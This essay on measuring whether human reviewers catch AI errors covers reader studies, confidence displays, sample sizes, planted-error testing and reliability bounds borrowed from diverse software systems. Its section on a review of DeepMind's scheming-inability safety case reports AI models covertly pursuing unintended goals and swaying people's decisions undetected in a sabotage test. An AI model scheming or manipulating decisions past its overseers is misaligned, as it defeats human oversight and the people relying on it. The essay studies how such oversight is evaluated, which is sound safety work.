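The meal experiment gives little support to the idea that explaining the AI's reasoning would help people reject wrong advice without any change in the order of work. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw an explanation, and people who got both at once were wrong on 92% of the questions the AI got wrong. Some of them also saw a statement of the AI's confidence when it was low, which made no significant difference. The explanations in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammography study had similarly limited effects.

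The veterinary experiment suggests one reason why confidence scores have so little effect. Radiologists saw a score for each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Scores of 59% and 60% provide almost the same evidence, but radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%. They seem to have responded much more to the triangle than to the number. Among those who judged first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Because they revised so few answers, much of this smaller rise must reflect differences in the X-rays.

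In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict on whether two faces matched. A similarity score appeared either automatically or on request. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people asked for the score, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did significantly worse when the AI was right, and any gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. They had probably asked because they already doubted the verdict, so the score may not have caused the disagreement. Kokje and colleagues also review three earlier face-matching studies, none of which found that similarity scores reduced reliance on wrong advice. One found a slight improvement, but only when the advice was correct.

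A confidence score can reduce the AI's influence specifically on cases it gets wrong only if the score tends to be lower on those cases and the reviewer notices it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its errors, so showing it would mostly have led people to follow all of the model's advice more, or all of it less. A developer who reports that a new display made reviewers agree with the AI less often therefore hasn't shown that they catch more of its mistakes, because they may just be rejecting more of its correct advice.

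## What evidence would support a claimed joint failure rate?

Developers of high-risk systems often have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who counts human review as a barrier in that argument is relying on a joint failure rate, even if the safety case doesn't include one.

Suppose a hospital claims that its AI and its radiologists are both wrong on 0.3% of scans. A record of 9,600 consecutive scans might be good evidence for this. The AI was wrong on 96 of them, or 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. The radiologists, who could see the AI's advice, were also wrong on 29 of those 96, or 30%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. Joint failures make up 0.30% of all scans, with an interval from 0.20% to 0.43%. The hospital also has to describe the mix of patients, scanners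 and difficult cases, because both error rates could change with it.

The hospital can't get the figure of 29 from a log of disagreements. When a radiologist overrules the AI, someone can check afterwards who was right. When both miss the same cancer, the log entry looks the same as one for a healthy patient. The hospital therefore also has to find out whether the two were right when they agreed, for instance by following the patients for several years.

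### A safety case that relied on human oversight

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show in tests.

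Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind never specifies this oversight, including who reviews the model's work, what they can block and how quickly they can intervene. They also dispute the premise, citing the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 a faulty software deployment there sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. They add that an AI can produce more output than people can realistically review, and that many copies of one model can make the same mistake.

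These examples show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how often. The closest figure comes from a DeepMind test. According to Barrett and colleagues, models in that test swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The test covers sabotage, so it provides little evidence about honest mistakes, but sabotage is what a case about scheming must address. If the same rates held in deployment, oversight would stop roughly half of such attempts, which would be useful but far weaker than DeepMind's premise.

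The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it as research. They recommend that developers describe each human control in enough detail for outsiders to assess it, and show that people applied it in the setting the case covers. They also ask for examples of failures and near misses, and a list of the changes to the model or its use that would invalidate the case.

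### How many AI errors does an estimate need?

To estimate the reviewer's error rate on AI-wrong cases to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

The number of AI-wrong cases needed, *n*, depends on *r*, the true rate in those cases. Since *r* is unknown in advance, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, finding 96 errors takes about 9,600 random cases.

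| AI's error rate | Random cases for a margin of 10 points | Random cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is to show that people catch its errors. Even if the radiologists caught all 96 errors, the hospital could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 3% of such errors. For systems that could cause severe harm, Barrett and colleagues say the usual requirement is a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion cases without a failure.

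To save the radiologists from reading all 9,600 scans, the hospital can run the AI on an archive first, then show the radiologists the 96 scans it got wrong, mixed with some it got right. The hospital still has to know the true outcome for every scan in the archive. This method also makes AI errors much more common than they are in practice, which may change how the radiologists behave.

The formula assumes 96 independent readings. Suppose eight radiologists each read 12 of the scans the AI got wrong. Some radiologists trust the AI more than others, so two readings by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of readings by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.1. The 96 readings then give about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 14.

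Giving each radiologist more scans doesn't solve this, because eight radiologists can't provide the equivalent of more than 8/0.1, or 80, independent readings. The margin therefore stays at about 11 points or more. The hospital needs more radiologists, unless its claim covers only these eight doing their usual share of the work.

Using the same scans repeatedly has a similar effect. In Taib and colleagues' study, ten readers made 140 readings of the 14 cancers that the software had missed. If the correlation between two readings of the same cancer were 0.3, those 140 readings would provide as much information as about 38 independent ones, and adding readers could never raise that equivalent number above 47.

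Engineers who assess pairs of programs also have to test the two together. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) explains that research has found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between the programs' failures. It distinguishes a black-box test, which counts only failures of the whole system, from a clear-box test, which records whether each program failed. A black-box test would be enough to estimate the hospital's 0.3%, but a clear-box test would also let the hospital update its estimate if the AI's error rate changed.

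The same paper uses Bayesian inference to combine test results with the assessors' prior beliefs. This can help when failures are few, but the result then depends on those beliefs, which even experts find hard to state precisely.

### Planted errors

A faster approach is to attach wrong advice to cases with known answers, mix them into ordinary work and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. The hospital then doesn't have to wait for the AI to make 96 mistakes, but it does have to stop any decision based on a planted error from reaching a patient, perhaps by using old scans. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends changing the test cases regularly and including matched cases without errors, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

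Planting errors frequently gives quick results but teaches reviewers that the AI is unreliable. If the hospital's AI was wrong on 2% of cases and the hospital planted wrong advice on another 8%, the threshold model's ideal reviewer would fail to catch 34% of the AI's misses during the test but 59% in normal work. Planting fewer errors would avoid this, but at one in every 500 cases, the hospital would need 48,000 readings to include 96 planted errors.

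Planted errors may also be more or less convincing than real ones. If the test's designers attach wrong advice to scans at random, most of those scans will be easier than the ones the AI actually gets wrong, so the measured miss rate may be too low. If they choose the most tempting mistakes, the rate may be too high.

Clues in the display can also bias the result in either direction. If a planted mark looks slightly different from the software's usual marks, reviewers can tell it is a test, which makes them seem better than they are. A real error might come with a warning sign, such as a low confidence score or a blurred image. A planted error on a sharp image with a high score lacks that warning and can make reviewers seem worse than they are.

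Comparing planted errors with some of the AI's real ones can reveal these biases, but the smaller sample limits the comparison's precision. Planted errors are therefore better for detecting changes in reviewers' performance than for measuring how well they perform, provided the tests stay equally difficult.

A miss rate measured at deployment may be out of date two years later. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers nuclear regulators who use AI to summarise and check safety documents. For Stein, the central question is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Reviewers might have months for each decision, which reduces time pressure, but over the years they may learn that the AI is nearly always right and stop checking. Stein recommends regular blind tests with inserted errors and treats a falling detection rate as a possible early warning.

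Stein has no measurements from AI-assisted nuclear review, which is still rare, and relies on evidence from medicine, aviation and defence. In one randomised study Stein cites, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Such results make the concern credible, but they don't show how quickly vigilance declines over years of use.

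Few errors can be inserted, too, when reviewers handle few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, an evaluator needs about 290 inserted errors from before the fall and 290 from after it. A regulator that handled 50 applications a year and inserted one error in each would need almost six years to collect each set. It could insert several errors in each application, but a reviewer who found one might then search harder for the others.

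### Arguing from little data

A developer with too few cases where the AI is wrong can start from the upper limit on the joint failure rate, which is the AI's error rate or the reviewers' error rate with the advice shown, whichever is lower. The reviewers' overall error rate is easier to estimate than their error rate on cases where the AI is wrong, because every case counts towards it.

Applying this limit separately to each kind of case can lower it. Suppose 90% of the hospital's scans are routine and 10% show dense tissue.

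| Kind of scan | Share | AI wrong | Radiologists wrong, advice shown | Most that both can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Dense tissue | 10% | 8.2% | 4% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.58% |

The overall rates alone would allow a joint failure rate of up to 1.0%, but the rates for each kind of scan reduce the limit to 0.58%. The limit falls because the radiologists do well on dense tissue, where the AI is weak. If they were wrong on 10% of those scans, the limit would still be 1.0%. *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2003) reports that such variation between kinds of case greatly affects the bounds for pairs of programs, and sometimes brings them very close to the true failure rate. The developer still needs enough data on each kind of case, and should allow for the uncertainty in every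 rate.

Another option is to show how the joint failure rate depends on *a*, the degree of dependence. The next table assumes an AI error rate of 1%. Its first column shows how often radiologists without advice would be wrong on the scans the AI gets wrong, so *a* represents only the influence of the advice.

| Unaided error rate on AI-wrong scans | a = 0 | a = 0.143 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 | a = 1 |
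|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.55% | 0.78% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.65% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.57% | 0.75% | 0.88% | 1.00% |

The hospital's claimed rate of 0.3% would require an *a* of 0.22 or less in the first row and zero in the second. Most values fitted to the reader studies were well above both.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start instead from an assessor's probability that dependence is "not worse than independence". With the error rates above, the AI and the radiologists would both be wrong on 0.03% of scans under independence and on at most 1% in the worst case. In a simplified version of the method, an assessor who was 90% sure of "not worse than independence", and assumed the worst otherwise, would expect a joint failure rate of up to 0.13%. More than three quarters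 of that comes from the assessor's 10% doubt. The reader studies give little reason to be anywhere near 90% sure when reviewers see the advice.

### Can one of the two be perfect?

In one situation, an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that errors are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant whose reactor shuts down if either of two protection systems requests it. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have no design faults, in which case it would never fail because of one. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

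1. If the secondary system is perfect, the pair never fails. The pair can fail only if the primary fails and the secondary is imperfect.
2. Assume that an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary does.
3. Whether the secondary is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether the primary will fail on a particular occasion.

Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(secondary is imperfect)

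Shared difficulty doesn't undermine this result because the second factor is the probability that the secondary system is imperfect, not its error rate. Both systems could still fail for a common reason, such as a mistaken safety requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that such a fault defeats both. If *C* is 1 in 100,000, the primary fails 1 time in 1,000 and the secondary has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the joint failure rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from *C*.

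The method does not suit a human reviewer. A radiologist who is sometimes wrong is certainly imperfect, so the second factor is 1 and the limit is the AI's own error rate, with no reduction for her check. Using her 3% error rate as the second factor would assume independence again. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts the result to special cases in which one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

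A simple automatic check might qualify. Suppose an AI proposes an overdose in 1% of prescriptions, and a pharmacy is 99% sure that its rule for blocking overdoses has no faults. The probability that the AI proposes an overdose and the rule fails to block it is then at most 0.01%, plus an allowance for common causes, such as a wrong body weight in the patient's record.

That allowance is worth keeping for human review. If a hospital files a scan under the wrong patient's name, the AI and the radiologist may both read the image correctly and still assign the diagnosis to the wrong patient. A study that uses correctly labelled scans would not detect this kind of failure.

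### Claiming a reduction without claiming independence

Even a reviewer who shares many of the AI's errors will catch some of them, so a developer might reasonably object that these demands are excessive. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about diverse software, noting that Airbus's flight-control systems had flown extensively with apparently no critical failure where the designers used diversity. But they also find very little evidence of how much diversity improves reliability, even on average.

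For human review, the conditional error rate gives the reduction directly:

share of AI errors caught = 1 − P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong)

In the example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors when she sees its advice. Her review therefore reduces the share of scans in which an AI error reaches the final decision from 10% to 6%, however strongly her errors depend on the AI's. With a sample of 100 AI errors, the 95% interval for the share she catches is about 30% to 50%, so a cautious developer would claim that review catches at least 30%.

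The developer also has to report the errors that the reviewer adds. She catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors but is wrong on 18 scans that the AI got right, so total errors fall only to 78. At Sizewell B, either protection system can shut down the reactor, so adding the second can't cause the plant to miss an emergency that the first would have caught. A reviewer, by contrast, has the final say and can overrule correct advice. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors, she increases total errors once she wrongly overrules more than about 0.4% of its correct advice.

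Some of those added errors may be acceptable, since an unnecessary follow-up scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer. Littlewood and Rushby treat needless shutdowns similarly, weighting each kind of failure by how much harm it does. A hospital can do the same if it counts missed cancers and false recalls separately.

A second reviewer can be included without assuming independence too:

P(all three wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(first reviewer wrong | AI wrong) × P(second reviewer wrong | both wrong)

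The last term is the hardest to measure. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the first reviewer misses 30% of its errors, a developer would need about 32,000 random cases to find 96 that both got wrong. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Without data on these cases, a developer can describe the second reviewer as a precaution but should not claim that the reviewer further reduces the joint failure rate.
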